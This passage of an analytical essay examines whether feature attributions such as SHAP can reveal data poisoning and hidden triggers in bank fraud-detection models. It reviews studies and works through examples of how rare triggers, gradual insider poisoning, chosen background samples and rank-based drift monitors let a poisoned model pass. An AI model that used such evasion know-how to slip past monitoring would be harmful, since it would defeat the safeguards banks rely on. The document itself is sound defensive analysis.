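### Whether poisoning changes which features matter

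Gradual poisoning can change a model's scores without changing which features it relies on. When crafted records halved the "both" cell's score, the payee and the amount kept their ranking and almost the same shares of the total attribution. The trigger, by contrast, gave a previously unused field an attribution of −0.211. A bank that looks for newly important features could catch that trigger, but to catch the gradual attack it would also have to monitor the size of attributions.

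Some triggers also barely change the feature ranking. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023), the attacker chose trigger features by their importance, which the researchers measured with five models trained on clean data, including XGBoost and a random forest. The rankings stayed mostly the same after poisoning. For example, the trigger feature ranked first both before and after.

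The amount in the four-cell model could serve as such a trigger. Suppose 1% of high payments are for one particular sum, and the poisoned model scores a payment of that sum to a new payee at 0.05 instead of 0.60. Against the clean background, the amount's attribution for this payment is −0.044, compared with +0.258 under the clean model. An attribution of −0.044 is strange only for a high payment, since an ordinary small payment to a new payee gets −0.065 for its amount. Over all traffic, the average size of the amount's attribution changes by about 0.00002.

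The comparison would also have to include the trigger. If the trigger value occurs in one transaction in 10,000, 1,000 randomly chosen trusted transactions and 200 background transactions have an 89% chance of all lacking it (0.9999^1,200). No mixture of them could then contain it, so the attributions would be the same under both models. Even if one of the 200 background transactions had the value in an otherwise unused field, that field's attribution on a "both" transfer would be only about 0.0009.

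So the first premise is true only in the weak sense that harmful poisoning changes the attributions of some transactions. Poisoning does not make different features important, which would have made it easy to detect.

### Simulated drones with false positions

The most direct test of comparing a model with a clean reference is in *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms*. Asadi, Rădulescu and Nowé (2025) simulated groups of drones that must choose which of them should work together to take measurements at a site. They trained a random forest on 10,000 simulated solutions to predict the best team from the drones' positions. They then added training records with false positions, at levels from 10% to 40%, and compared the poisoned models' average SHAP values over 100 cases with those of the clean model.

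The difference was not statistically significant at 20% poisoning (p = 0.2574), but it was at 30% (p = 0.0005) and 40% (p = 0.0007). According to the paper's abstract, the effects can be identified above 10%, but the 20% result does not support this.

The statistical test was also crude. A Mann–Whitney U test measures whether the values in one group tend to be larger than those in another. The reported statistics fit groups of about 56 values rather than 100, so the researchers may have compared one average per input. The test doesn't account for which input each value belongs to, so it would not detect a change if two inputs swapped importance. A bank might do better with the same data by comparing attributions separately for each input.

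A bigger problem is that nobody would have needed SHAP to notice this attack, because at 40% poisoning the model's accuracy had fallen from 91% to 63%. The decline was just as obvious for a poisoned insurance-fraud model in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025). It caught 88% of fraudulent claims before the attack and 47% afterwards, while its overall accuracy fell from 97.2% to 74.5%. An insurer that tested such a model on verified claims would reject it. Attributions would be most useful against poisoning that leaves accuracy almost unchanged.

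### Poisoned participants in federated learning

The largest body of evidence comes from federated learning, in which participants train a shared model without pooling their data. The server that combines their updates can compute attributions for each participant's model and compare them across participants, without a reference model.

Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues (2024) developed such a method in *SHERPA*. The server computes SHAP values for each participant's model on a few sample inputs, producing one set per participant and class. A clustering algorithm then groups similar sets. Honest models should have similar attributions for the same class, so each cluster should contain only one class. The server gives suspicion points to participants whose attributions fall in a cluster with mixed classes, and removes participants with above-average totals.

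The researchers tested the method on images and on two tables of network traffic, where the task was to tell attacks from normal traffic. The traffic data are more like the data used in fraud scoring. In the results below, 10 of the 20 participants had trained on random labels.

| Data | Poisoned participants caught | Honest participants removed |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90% | 0% |
| Fashion images | 92% | 6% |
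| Network traffic, NSL-KDD | 98% | 24% |
| Network traffic, 5G-NIDD | 86% | 16% |

On NSL-KDD, the attack lowered the shared model's accuracy from 95.7% to 93.8%, and the defence restored it to 95.3%. This is better evidence for attributions than the drone study, because the method found nearly all the poisoned participants even though the attack did limited damage to accuracy. But it also removed almost a quarter of the honest ones. The removal rule makes some such errors likely, because whenever the totals differ, at least one participant will be above average, even if nobody has attacked.

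Detection depends heavily on how the server uses the attributions. In another test on the digits, with between 10% and 80% of participants poisoned, Sandeepa and colleagues classified 98% to 100% of participants correctly. MOAT, an earlier method that also uses SHAP values but applies a threshold instead of clustering, classified only 43% to 67% correctly. The number of sample inputs also mattered. When the models classified faces into two classes, accuracy was 56% with one sample image and 94% with five. Fraud models also have two classes, so a bank should not rely on only a few trusted transactions.

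Random labels are easy to detect, though. A model trained on them has no consistent basis for its predictions, and the attributions of such models formed their own cluster. A fraudster wants particular frauds to look genuine and everything else to stay normal. The nearest equivalent in the study is an attack in which three of ten participants swapped the labels of the digits 1 and 7. Their attributions for "7" fell in the honest participants' cluster for "1", and vice versa, so a person looking at a plot could see the swap. However, the published scoring rule penalises everyone in a mixed cluster, so it would give honest and poisoned participants the same number of points for the swapped digits.

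In *Data poisoning detection in federated learning*, Khuu, Fischer and colleagues (2024) combined SHAP values with support vector machines and report that this method can effectively separate malicious from honest participants. They also found that a few attackers could considerably reduce the shared model's performance after a single round of training. A support vector machine used in this way must learn from examples of both kinds of participant, but a bank is unlikely to have confirmed examples of poisoned models.

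Attackers can also target the explanations themselves. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) tested an attack in which some participants altered their data or the attributions they reported, to steer the shared model's explanations while keeping most labels correct. When 10% of participants took part, the explanations of handwritten digits hardly changed under any training method. Above 20%, they changed sharply under most methods, and the share of the 128 most important pixels that differed from clean training rose by about 0.38, or some 49 pixels. The result at 10% is relevant to detection because it suggests that explanations can remain stable while a sizeable minority of participants is dishonest.

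These methods could suit a group of banks that train a shared fraud model. But an online bank for students and a private bank for wealthy families would have different attributions even if neither had poisoned the data. A bank that trains its model alone has no other participants to compare itself with.

### Alarms for unusual attributions

A bank could also look for single transactions with unusual attributions. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) tested this against evasion rather than poisoning in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*. For each predicted class, they recorded the lowest and highest SHAP value of each feature among genuine training records. They treated a new record as suspicious if any of its SHAP values fell outside the range for that feature and class.

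The experiments covered seven attacks on four kinds of tree-based model, using data about Twitter users, intensive-care patients and video transmissions. The table shows the lowest and highest shares of successful attacks that the alarm caught.

| Model | Twitter users | Intensive-care patients | Video transmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 26–100% | 2–29% | 0.4–90% |
| LightGBM | 41–80% | 2–22% | 0.6–7% |
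| XGBoost | 22–92% | 3–7% | 0.4–39% |
| Random forest | 31–100% | 0–4% | 0–88% |

For the random forest on intensive-care data, the alarm caught none of the successful attacks of two types and at most 4% of those of any other type. This may be partly because the data cover tens of thousands of patients, while the Twitter data cover fewer than 5,000 users. With so many patients, the highest and lowest values lie far apart, and an attack can more easily stay between them. A bank that computed its ranges from millions of payments would make this even easier. It could use narrower limits, such as the middle 99.9% of values, but would then get more false alarms.

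In one attack on the gradient-boosted model for video transmissions, the SHAP alarm caught 90% of the altered records, while two detectors that searched the feature values for unusual inputs caught almost none. But with XGBoost on the Twitter data, one of those detectors caught nearly every record altered by a different attack, and the alarm caught 26%. Itzhakev and colleagues therefore recommend using the alarm together with such detectors.

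*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) reports much better results for connected household and industrial devices. Its detector learns to reconstruct the usual pattern of SHAP values and flags records that it reconstructs badly. Against one common attack, FGSM, it was right 99.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 0.45% of clean records. FGSM shifts many inputs by a small step in whichever direction increases the model's error, so it probably disturbs the attributions more than an attack that changes a few carefully chosen features. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the detector would catch other attacks.

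Poisoning could also distort the normal range these alarms rely on. In evasion, the model and its training data are clean, so the range is reliable. After poisoning, the training data includes the crafted records, labelled as legitimate. If the bank recomputed its ranges from the new model and data, the trigger field's attribution of −0.211 would fall inside the normal range, because the records that planted the trigger would have similar attributions. The bank would have to take its ranges from data it trusts, and it would then face the same choice of reference as before.

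### No test on a retrained fraud model

No published study seems to have compared a fraud model's attributions before and after the model was retrained on crafted transactions. The available tests use other kinds of data, and most involve far more poisoning than an outside fraudster managed in the simulated attack on an Italian bank's customers.

| Study | Attack | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Asadi and colleagues | False drone positions | 10% to 40% of records |
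| Sandeepa and colleagues | Mainly random labels | 10% to 80% of participants |
| *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* | Steering of explanations | 10% of participants and above |
| Paladini and colleagues | Crafted bank transfers | 0.011% to 0.043% of records |

The drone study found a clear difference at 30% poisoning. In the bank's data, 30% would be about 143,000 transfers, at least 700 times as many as the simulated fraudster placed.

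The overall share can mislead, however, because a few crafted records can dominate a small group, as in the four-cell example. If the bank compared attributions separately for small groups of similar payments, it might notice a change that an average over all its trusted transactions would hide. But it would also make many more comparisons, and some would look alarming by chance.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) planted effective triggers in models that detect network attacks by changing as little as one in 100,000 training records, without reducing performance on clean data. Triggers based on timing, or on several features together, were particularly effective. The paper proposes a diagnosis of the trained model that identifies the features involved, so it is closer to a bank's situation than the drone or federated studies. But its attacker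 changes the training records directly, which only an insider could do at a bank.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could repeat the bank-transfer simulation and, at each retraining, also train a second model on the same data without the crafted transfers. They could then explain both models' scores for a fixed set of trusted transfers and measure how far the attributions differ. They would also need to measure how far attributions differ between two clean models trained in successive weeks, because a poisoned model that differed no more than that would pass the check. Comparing the poisoned and clean models' scores for the same transfers would show whether the attributions had found anything that the scores alone would have missed.

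## Whether attributions report what the model relies on

Comparing clean and poisoned models would find only changes that show up in the attributions. The argument's second premise is that attributions reflect how the model uses its features. They can be misleading by accident, because of the background sample or overlapping features, and someone who controls the training can make them misleading on purpose.

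### When every background transaction contains the trigger

In case B, an unusual value in an optional field cuts the score of a high payment to a new payee from 0.60 to 0.05. The field's attribution is −0.211, measured against a background in which 1% of transactions have the value. Suppose instead that every background transaction has it.

Let S be any set of known features that leaves out the trigger field. For v(S), the trigger field comes from each background transaction, and for v(S with trigger) it comes from the payment. The field has the same value in both places, so the model scores exactly the same mixtures twice:

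v(S with trigger) − v(S) = 0 for every S.

The Shapley value is a weighted sum of these differences, so it is exactly zero. If the background otherwise resembles the clean data, the score of 0.05 breaks down into a base value of 0.005, plus 0.029 for the new payee and 0.016 for the high amount. An analyst would see two mild risk factors and no attribution to the field that lowered the score by 0.55.

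The trigger's attribution shrinks gradually as more of the background transactions have the trigger's value. If a share q of them has it, and it is equally common in all four cells, the attribution is −0.2136 · (1 − q), which is −0.107 when q is 0.5 and −0.021 when q is 0.9.

A random sample of all traffic would rarely contain so many copies of an unusual value. The problem arises when a bank picks a background that resembles the payment, which is often sensible. For example, if the field identifies a partner shop, an analyst may want to compare a payment with others from the same shop. Psychoula and colleagues found no obvious reference point for fraud detection and suggest choosing one that users find intuitive, such as blacklisted accounts.

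Comparing the model with a clean reference would still raise an alarm here. With the same background, the clean model's attributions are 0.331 for the new payee and 0.258 for the high amount, so both drop by more than 90%. But the bank would then investigate the payee and the amount, even though the cause is a third field.

### Overlapping features

Banks compute many aggregated features from the same few payments. If a payee is new, that also affects the 30-day total sent to them, the number of payments they have received and the days since the first one.

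Suppose six such features replace the yes/no feature in the four-cell model. The new model averages six small models, each using the amount and one of the six features, and gives every transaction the same score as before. By additivity, each of the six features gets a sixth of the yes/no feature's attribution, or 0.055, while the high amount keeps its 0.258. The amount now looks like the main reason for the score, although the payee's history still contributes more in total.

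This also weakens a comparison between models. When crafted records halved the score of the "both" cell, the new payee's attribution fell by about 0.165. Divided among six features, that is less than 0.03 each, so only the change in the amount's attribution would exceed an alarm limit of 0.05.

The bank can add up the attributions of features that describe the same thing, which here gives exactly 0.331 again. The sum does not always equal what a single combined feature would receive. If a high score required all six payee-history features and the high amount at once, each of the seven would get a seventh of the effect, so the payee's history would get six sevenths instead of the half that a single combined feature would get. In a comparison between two models, this difference matters less than grouping the features the same way both times.

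The result also depends on how the bank fills in unknown features. The interventional definition, used so far, ignores what the known features imply about the unknown ones, whereas the conditional definition averages only over transactions that match the known features. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only when the features are independent. Suppose the four-cell model uses its new-payee feature, and the data also contain an exact duplicate that the model ignores. For a "both" transfer, with the clean training records as background, the attributions are:

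| Definition | New payee | Ignored duplicate | High amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.331 | 0 | 0.258 |
| Conditional | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.357 |

Changing the duplicate would not change the model's scores, yet the conditional definition gives the duplicate as much credit as the feature the model uses. The interventional definition always gives zero credit to a feature the model ignores, so it is better suited to a search for poisoning.

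However, it mixes values from different transactions, so some of the payments it scores could never happen, such as one to a payee who has received €2,000 but no payments in the last 30 days. The training data contained no such payments, so the model's scores for them are partly arbitrary. Two clean models could therefore give every real payment the same score and still have different attributions. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes the same mixing in a general-purpose version of SHAP, and notes that LIME changes features independently of each other.

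*RelShap* offers a compromise that accounts for known dependencies, such as the formula for an aggregated feature. Its worked example is a model αX₁ + βX₂ in which X₂ is computed from X₁. Ordinary interventional attribution gives X₂ the amount β(X₂ − its mean). If the calculation includes the fact that X₁ determines X₂, half of that credit moves to X₁. For a fraud model, this would shift some credit from a feature like "distance from the usual amount" to the amount itself, which is the part a fraudster can choose.

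### Different importance after retraining

Overlap can also change the attributions from one training run to the next. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68% of them. In such cases, retraining a model on the same data with a different random seed can change which feature ranks as most important. In their example, a credit model uses both income and the ratio of debt to income, and each feature can rank first in about half of 20 training runs.

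In gradient boosting, the imbalance arises because trees learn in sequence. If the first tree happens to use income, it removes much of the error that the debt ratio could also have explained, so later trees gain less from using the debt ratio. Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the attributions of two equally useful features with correlation ρ. At a correlation of 0.9, one feature would look 5.3 times as important as the other. To fit their experiments, the formula needed a correction that makes the ratio smaller. In random forests, whose trees learn separately, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

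They also prove that no ranking of overlapping features can simultaneously reflect each model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature above or below every other. One model can rely more on the first of two overlapping features while an equally good model relies more on the second, so a fixed ranking that puts one feature above the other must be wrong about one of the models. The researchers checked the proofs by computer, which confirms the logic but not the assumptions behind the formulas, for instance that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees use it.

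Caraker and colleagues note that SHAP computes the Shapley values correctly for each model. The two models use their features differently, and the attributions reflect this. A bank could therefore see a large change in attributions that has nothing to do with the data, let alone with an attack. They propose averaging the attributions over at least 25 models, which reduces reversals to below 1% but ranks interchangeable features as tied. A bank would have to train at least 25 versions of both the new model and the reference. Adding up the attributions of overlapping features would probably remove much of the instability with far less computation.

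### Different methods, different reasons

Two methods can also give different explanations of the same model's score. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A correlation of 1 would mean that the methods ranked the features identically, and 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated.

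Psychoula and colleagues saw a milder version of this with one card payment, for which LIME and SHAP picked similar features but ranked them differently. They judged both methods against the ten most important features of a logistic regression. LIME's list included seven of these and SHAP's eight. That standard is doubtful for other kinds of model, because a random forest may catch the same fraud using different features.

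*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* treats it as established that LIME's results also depend on its random sampling, and SHAP's on how the features are represented. A bank that starts recording amounts in bands instead of euros could therefore see its attributions change even if fraud had not. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME on synthetic data.

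A bank can avoid most of this by using the same method, background, representation and random seed for both models, but it still would not know which method is right. Sarpong and Commey think that question is usually ill-posed, because the methods satisfy different axioms and the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. The choice of method does affect what the bank can detect, because a change that is large in one method's attributions may be small in another's.

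### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a more general limit that applies to complete and linear attribution methods. Completeness is another name for Shapley's efficiency axiom, and linearity extends additivity to weighted sums of models.

Interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

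Suppose someone uses the attributions for one payment to judge how the model behaves on similar payments, for instance whether a slightly larger amount would raise the score. Whatever rule she uses, her worst-case success rates for the two possible answers add up to at most 100%, which is no better than guessing at random. For example, if her rule is right at least 90% of the time when a larger amount would raise the score, then for some models it is right at most 10% of the time when a larger amount would not.

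A model with one feature shows why. Suppose it uses only the amount, gives a €900 payment a score of 0.20, and has an average score of 0.02 over background payments of €50 and €120. By completeness, the amount's attribution is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. The calculation does not use the model's score for a €950 payment, so the attribution is 0.18 whether that score is 0.60 or 0.01.

Bilodeau and colleagues also found results close to random guessing in their experiments on tabular data, so the problem is not confined to models invented for a proof. Shapley values have both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues misread the theorem when they describe it as showing that the two cannot coexist.

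In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a related result by measuring how much an explanation narrows down the possible models. They take all the models that give a payment the observed score, then keep only those that would also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original, measured by how well its members could fit random labels. By this standard, a SHAP explanation is uninformative for decision trees in general, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow.

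Fraud models fall between these cases. A gradient-boosted model consists of shallow trees, but it may have hundreds of them, and a single tree that gave the same scores would usually be deep. The favourable result therefore doesn't directly apply. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could make explanations more useful by disclosing how simple or robust the model is, or by explaining a whole region around a payment.

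### Whether the theorems cover a comparison of two models

A bank looking for poisoning has an easier task than the person in these theorems, because the bank has both models, can explain thousands of payments, and first wants to know whether anything has changed.

Exact interventional Shapley values depend only on the model's scores. If two models give different attributions for the same payment and background, they must therefore score differently at least one input that takes each feature value from either the payment or the background. The impossibility theorems don't contradict this. The difference might still be harmless, since it could involve only payments that never occur, or it could result from a new random seed.

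Identical attributions are much weaker evidence. In the one-feature example, a reference model could score €950 at 0.60 and a poisoned one at 0.01, and the attributions for the €900 payment would be the same. Explaining more payments helps, because one of them may be close to €950. But no finite number of explanations can rule out a change if the model can behave differently between the explained payments. A difference in attributions is therefore a reason for a bank to investigate, but finding none doesn't prove that a model is clean.

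Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by querying the model repeatedly. In case B, the bank could score a large payment to a new payee, put the unusual value in the optional field and score it again. The drop in the score would show the trigger's full effect, which its attribution understates.

Choosing which changes to try is difficult. With 30 features and ten alternative values for each, changing one feature at a time takes 300 queries per payment, and changing every pair of features takes 43,500. The bank would also have to include the unusual value among the ten. Attributions could help it choose which features to test first, and it could then use queries to measure their effect directly.

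### Deliberate concealment

Researchers have also trained models in which a planted trigger keeps working while its attribution stays close to zero. In such a model, a small attribution is weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter.

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) presents a defence against a related deception, in which an organisation hides from an auditor which features its model uses. The auditor can only submit cases and see the decisions. The defence is meant to detect the concealment and recover the hidden features, whether the auditor uses LIME or SHAP.

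They tested it on data about reoffending, credit and crime rates, using five models with concealment and three without for each explanation method. With a suitable alarm threshold, it detected every case of concealment and raised no false alarms. Any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 worked for SHAP, but only values between 0.11 and 0.12 worked for LIME. The researchers found these ranges after seeing the results, so an auditor with a new model might well miss the right threshold.

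The defence also largely restored the explanations. In one test with LIME on the reoffending data, concealment reduced the correlation between the explanations and the features the model used from 0.31 to 0.10, and the defence brought it back to 0.31. Race, which the model used but the concealment had hidden, reappeared among the most important features.

These results cover only one form of concealment and do not come from fraud data. Carmichael and Scheirer did not consider an organisation that hides its behaviour only some of the time, a case that would be closer to a trigger that appears in one payment in 10,000. They also note that an auditor needs realistic sample cases, which can be hard to collect, though a bank would have plenty.

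A bank that buys a fraud model is in much the same position as their auditor, because the supplier controls the training and may let the bank do nothing but submit payments. An employee who runs the bank's own training could also conceal a trigger. Concealing one would probably be much harder for someone who can edit records but can't control how the model is trained.

A fraudster who only submits transactions can't change how the bank trains its model, and he is unlikely to know which explanation method or background sample it uses. If he did plant a trigger, ordinary training would determine its attribution.

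## Whether a monitor or an analyst would recognise the attack

Even if the attacker doesn't conceal the attack and the attributions change, the bank still has to tell that change apart from the many with innocent causes. It could use software that tracks attributions and raises alarms, or hope that its fraud analysts notice odd explanations in their daily work.

### What attribution monitors compare

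*Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes an alarm at Google in October 2019. A monitor detected that a model that recommended content to users was relying much less on one of its features. The model's accuracy had also dropped. An engineer retrained the model, which then relied more on two other features, and its accuracy recovered. The cause was an infrastructure change that had left the original feature without values in many cases.

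Taly and Sato recommend such monitors for tasks where labels arrive late, and they give fraud detection as an example. The engineer's remedy of retraining would fail against poisoning, though, because the model would learn the same thing from the same crafted records.

Google, Microsoft and AWS all offer this kind of monitoring to their cloud customers. According to Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift*, Google's monitor can compare a feature's attributions on live data with those on either the training data or earlier live data. The monitors described in Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* and AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* compare live data with training data, and Microsoft's accepts no other reference for attributions. Microsoft's standard setup tracks only the inputs, the scores and the quality of the data, not attributions.

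These comparisons use the same model to compute attributions for the training data and for live payments. Crafted records that change the model can therefore change both sets of attributions, so a poisoned model can pass from its first day. The monitors are meant to detect changes in the payments reaching a model rather than changes in the model itself. To look for poisoning, a bank would have to keep the attributions from an earlier version of the model and use them as the baseline. Taly and Sato mention tracking attributions across retraining as a further use.

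The choice of formula matters too. AWS and Microsoft both use a measure called NDCG, which compares two rankings. Let a(f) be the average attribution of feature f in the baseline, fᵢ the feature that ranks i-th there, and f′ᵢ the feature that ranks i-th in live data. Then

NDCG = [Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)] / [Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)]

In AWS's example, a model for college admissions has baseline attributions of 0.70 for the test score, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. The order is reversed in live data, so the measure is (0.05 + 0.315 + 0.35) / (0.70 + 0.315 + 0.025) = 0.69. AWS raises an alert when the measure is below 0.90, so this change would trigger one.

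This formula uses only the order of the live attributions. In case A, the crafted records lowered the attributions of the new payee and the high amount but left them in the same order, so NDCG would be exactly 1, the best possible value. Even if the two had swapped places, NDCG would fall only to 0.98, because their baseline averages of 0.020 and 0.018 are so close. In case B, the trigger field ranks last in the average both before and after poisoning, so NDCG would again be 1. An alert would also give the bank little information, since AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* describes a single combined score with no field for the feature responsible. AWS closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026.

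Google's method compares the average size of each attribution, so it could detect the fall in case A if the bank supplied the old baseline. It would still miss case B.

### Looking at whole explanations instead of averages

In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) developed a more sensitive comparison. They use one model to compute the attributions of every case in a validation set and a new dataset, then train a second, simpler model to predict which dataset each case's attributions came from. If the second model does no better than chance, the new data interact with the first model in the same way as the old.

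One experiment used 50,000 pairs of numbers from each of two distributions. The two numbers in a pair were independent in the first distribution and slightly correlated (0.2) in the second, but each number taken alone was distributed the same way in both. A standard statistical test on the inputs found no difference (p = 0.33 and 0.60). The same test on the SHAP values did find one, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷, because the model's output depended on the product of the two numbers. Similarly, a bank that monitors SHAP values could notice that high amounts and new payees have begun to occur together, even if neither has become more common.

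This method would also miss a rare trigger. Mougan and colleagues measure success by the AUC, the probability that the second model ranks a random new payment above a random old one, which is 0.5 for guessing. If a share ε of new payments has completely distinctive attributions and the rest are indistinguishable from old ones, the best possible AUC is 0.5 + ε/2. When ε is one in 10,000, that is 0.50005, an increase far smaller than the variation of about 0.004 expected by chance when each dataset holds 10,000 payments.

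### Holidays, new products and new frauds

Google Cloud lists seasonal changes, unusual events and changes in how a company records its data among the common causes of attribution drift. Seasonal changes can be as large as the effect of an attack. Suppose the share of payments going to new payees doubles in December in the four-cell model, so that the "new payee only" cell grows from 9% to 18% of traffic and the "both" cell from 1% to 2%. High payments to familiar payees stay at 20%. The table gives the average size of each attribution, with the clean training records as background throughout.

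| | New payee | High amount |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, ordinary month | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Clean model, December | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| Poisoned model, ordinary month | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Poisoned model, December | 0.017 | 0.014 |

(The earlier figures of 0.014 and 0.013 for the poisoned model were calculated using its own training records as both background and traffic.) The holidays raise the averages by almost half even when the model doesn't change. They also hide the attack, because a poisoned model in December looks more like a clean model in an ordinary month than a clean model in December does.

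A bank avoids this problem if it explains the same trusted transactions every time, but the check can still raise a false alarm when a model correctly learns a new kind of fraud. Suppose a new scam uses small payments to new payees, and the share of fraud in the "new payee only" cell rises from 2% to 10%. After the bank retrains on correctly labelled records, the new payee's attribution for such a payment rises from 0.074 to 0.138. This rise of 0.064 exceeds the alarm limit of 0.05 from the earlier example, so the check would hold back the correctly retrained model.

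The bank could look only for changes that lower scores, since a thief wants low scores. This would remove the alarm about the new scam, but other genuine changes lower scores too. For example, if the first customers to use a new instant transfer service happen to be careful people who suffer no fraud, the model may learn that an instant transfer is a sign of safety. A field that never mattered before would then lower scores, just as a trigger does. The bank would know that it had launched the service, which explains the change but doesn't rule out that someone is exploiting it.

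### How old the reference should be

In the earlier example, an insider lowered the "both" cell's score from 0.60 to 0.30 over six retrainings, and the new payee's attribution fell by 0.0275 each time. Only a comparison with an older model revealed the attack, but that comparison needs a wider alarm limit because genuine changes also build up between the two models.

How much an older reference helps depends on how the genuine changes behave. Suppose clean retraining moves the attribution up or down at random with a standard deviation of 0.02. Random movements partly cancel, so after k retrainings their total has a standard deviation of 0.02 · √k, while the attack has contributed 0.0275 · k. The figures below assume the bank sets its limit at three standard deviations.

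| Retrainings since the reference | Fall caused by the attack | Alarm limit | Score of the "both" cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.060 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.085 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.110 | 0.120 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.165 | 0.147 | 0.30 |

Comparing each model with the previous version would probably never raise an alarm, because each step of 0.0275 is less than half the limit of 0.060. Comparing it with the original model raises one at about the fifth retraining. By then the bank would have accepted these payments without review for two rounds, because the score fell below the review threshold of 0.50 at the third retraining.

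The advantage disappears if genuine changes keep going in one direction, for example when customers steadily move their shopping online. Both totals then grow in proportion to k, so the attack stands out no more than it did at the first step. For seasonal habits, a model from the same month of the previous year may be a better reference than one from last month, although its training data would not include the past year's new frauds.

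A clean reference stops helping once the bank replaces it, which could easily happen after a false alarm. If staff conclude that the changes are ordinary drift and adopt the new model as the baseline, any poisoning in that model becomes part of the standard for later versions. Microsoft's data monitors can use either a fixed reference period or one that moves forward with the calendar. With the moving period, the baseline is replaced automatically.

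A bank could keep two references, one recent and one old, and investigate any change from either. It would then have to handle the alarms from both.

### How many alarms would be false

Testing many features every week can produce many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a bank tests 174 features weekly and each test has a 1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. The bank should expect 174 × 52 × 0.01 ≈ 90 false alarms a year. If the features were independent, about one week in six would have none. Overlapping features tend to raise alarms together, so more weeks would be free of them, but the expected yearly total would be the same.

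The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence before a test raises an alarm. Dividing the 1% by 174 reduces the expected number of false alarms to about one every two years. However, a feature's attribution must then move by about 4.0 standard errors to raise an alarm, instead of 2.6, so slow poisoning can stay hidden for longer. Google Cloud suggests monitoring groups of related features instead. With 20 groups and the original 1% rate, the bank would get about ten false alarms a year, but it would miss an attack that shifted attribution between two features in the same group.

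The second calculation concerns whole model versions. Suppose 1 version in 100 is poisoned, and a monitor catches 80% of the poisoned versions but also raises an alarm for 10% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 versions:

- 10 are poisoned, and the monitor catches 8 of them;
- 990 are clean, and the monitor raises an alarm for 99 of them.

Only 8 of the 107 alarms, about 7%, are real. A bank that retrained weekly would investigate about five false alarms a year and find a poisoned model roughly once every two and a half years. By then its staff may well have stopped expecting to find one. Microsoft advises customers to set thresholds with people who know the model, to avoid this kind of alert fatigue.

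The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common poisoning is, which nobody knows for fraud models. If it affected 1 version in 1,000, less than 1% of alarms would be real. If it affected 1 in 100, cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise the share of real alarms to 45%, whereas catching every poisoned version would raise it only to 9%. Alarms could still be useful if they were easy to check, for example if a bank could quickly see whether a few linked accounts had supplied most of the new records.

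### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Analysts who work through alerts might notice that the explanations for a model's scores look strange. Researchers have tested whether explanations help analysts with an easier task, judging transactions. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three professional fraud analysts, using a model in daily use at an online retailer. The analysts judged 200 transactions from the raw data alone, then 200 with the fraud score added, and finally 300 with each of three kinds of explanation, which listed the six features with the largest attributions. Half of the transactions were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

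| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 |

Seeing the model's score made the analysts faster but less accurate, hardly better than guessing. Adding explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but the difference from the score alone was not statistically significant. LIME's explanations were also repetitive. They used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in about 90% of the explanations. An analyst who sees the same reasons in almost every case has little chance of learning to recognise an unusual explanation.

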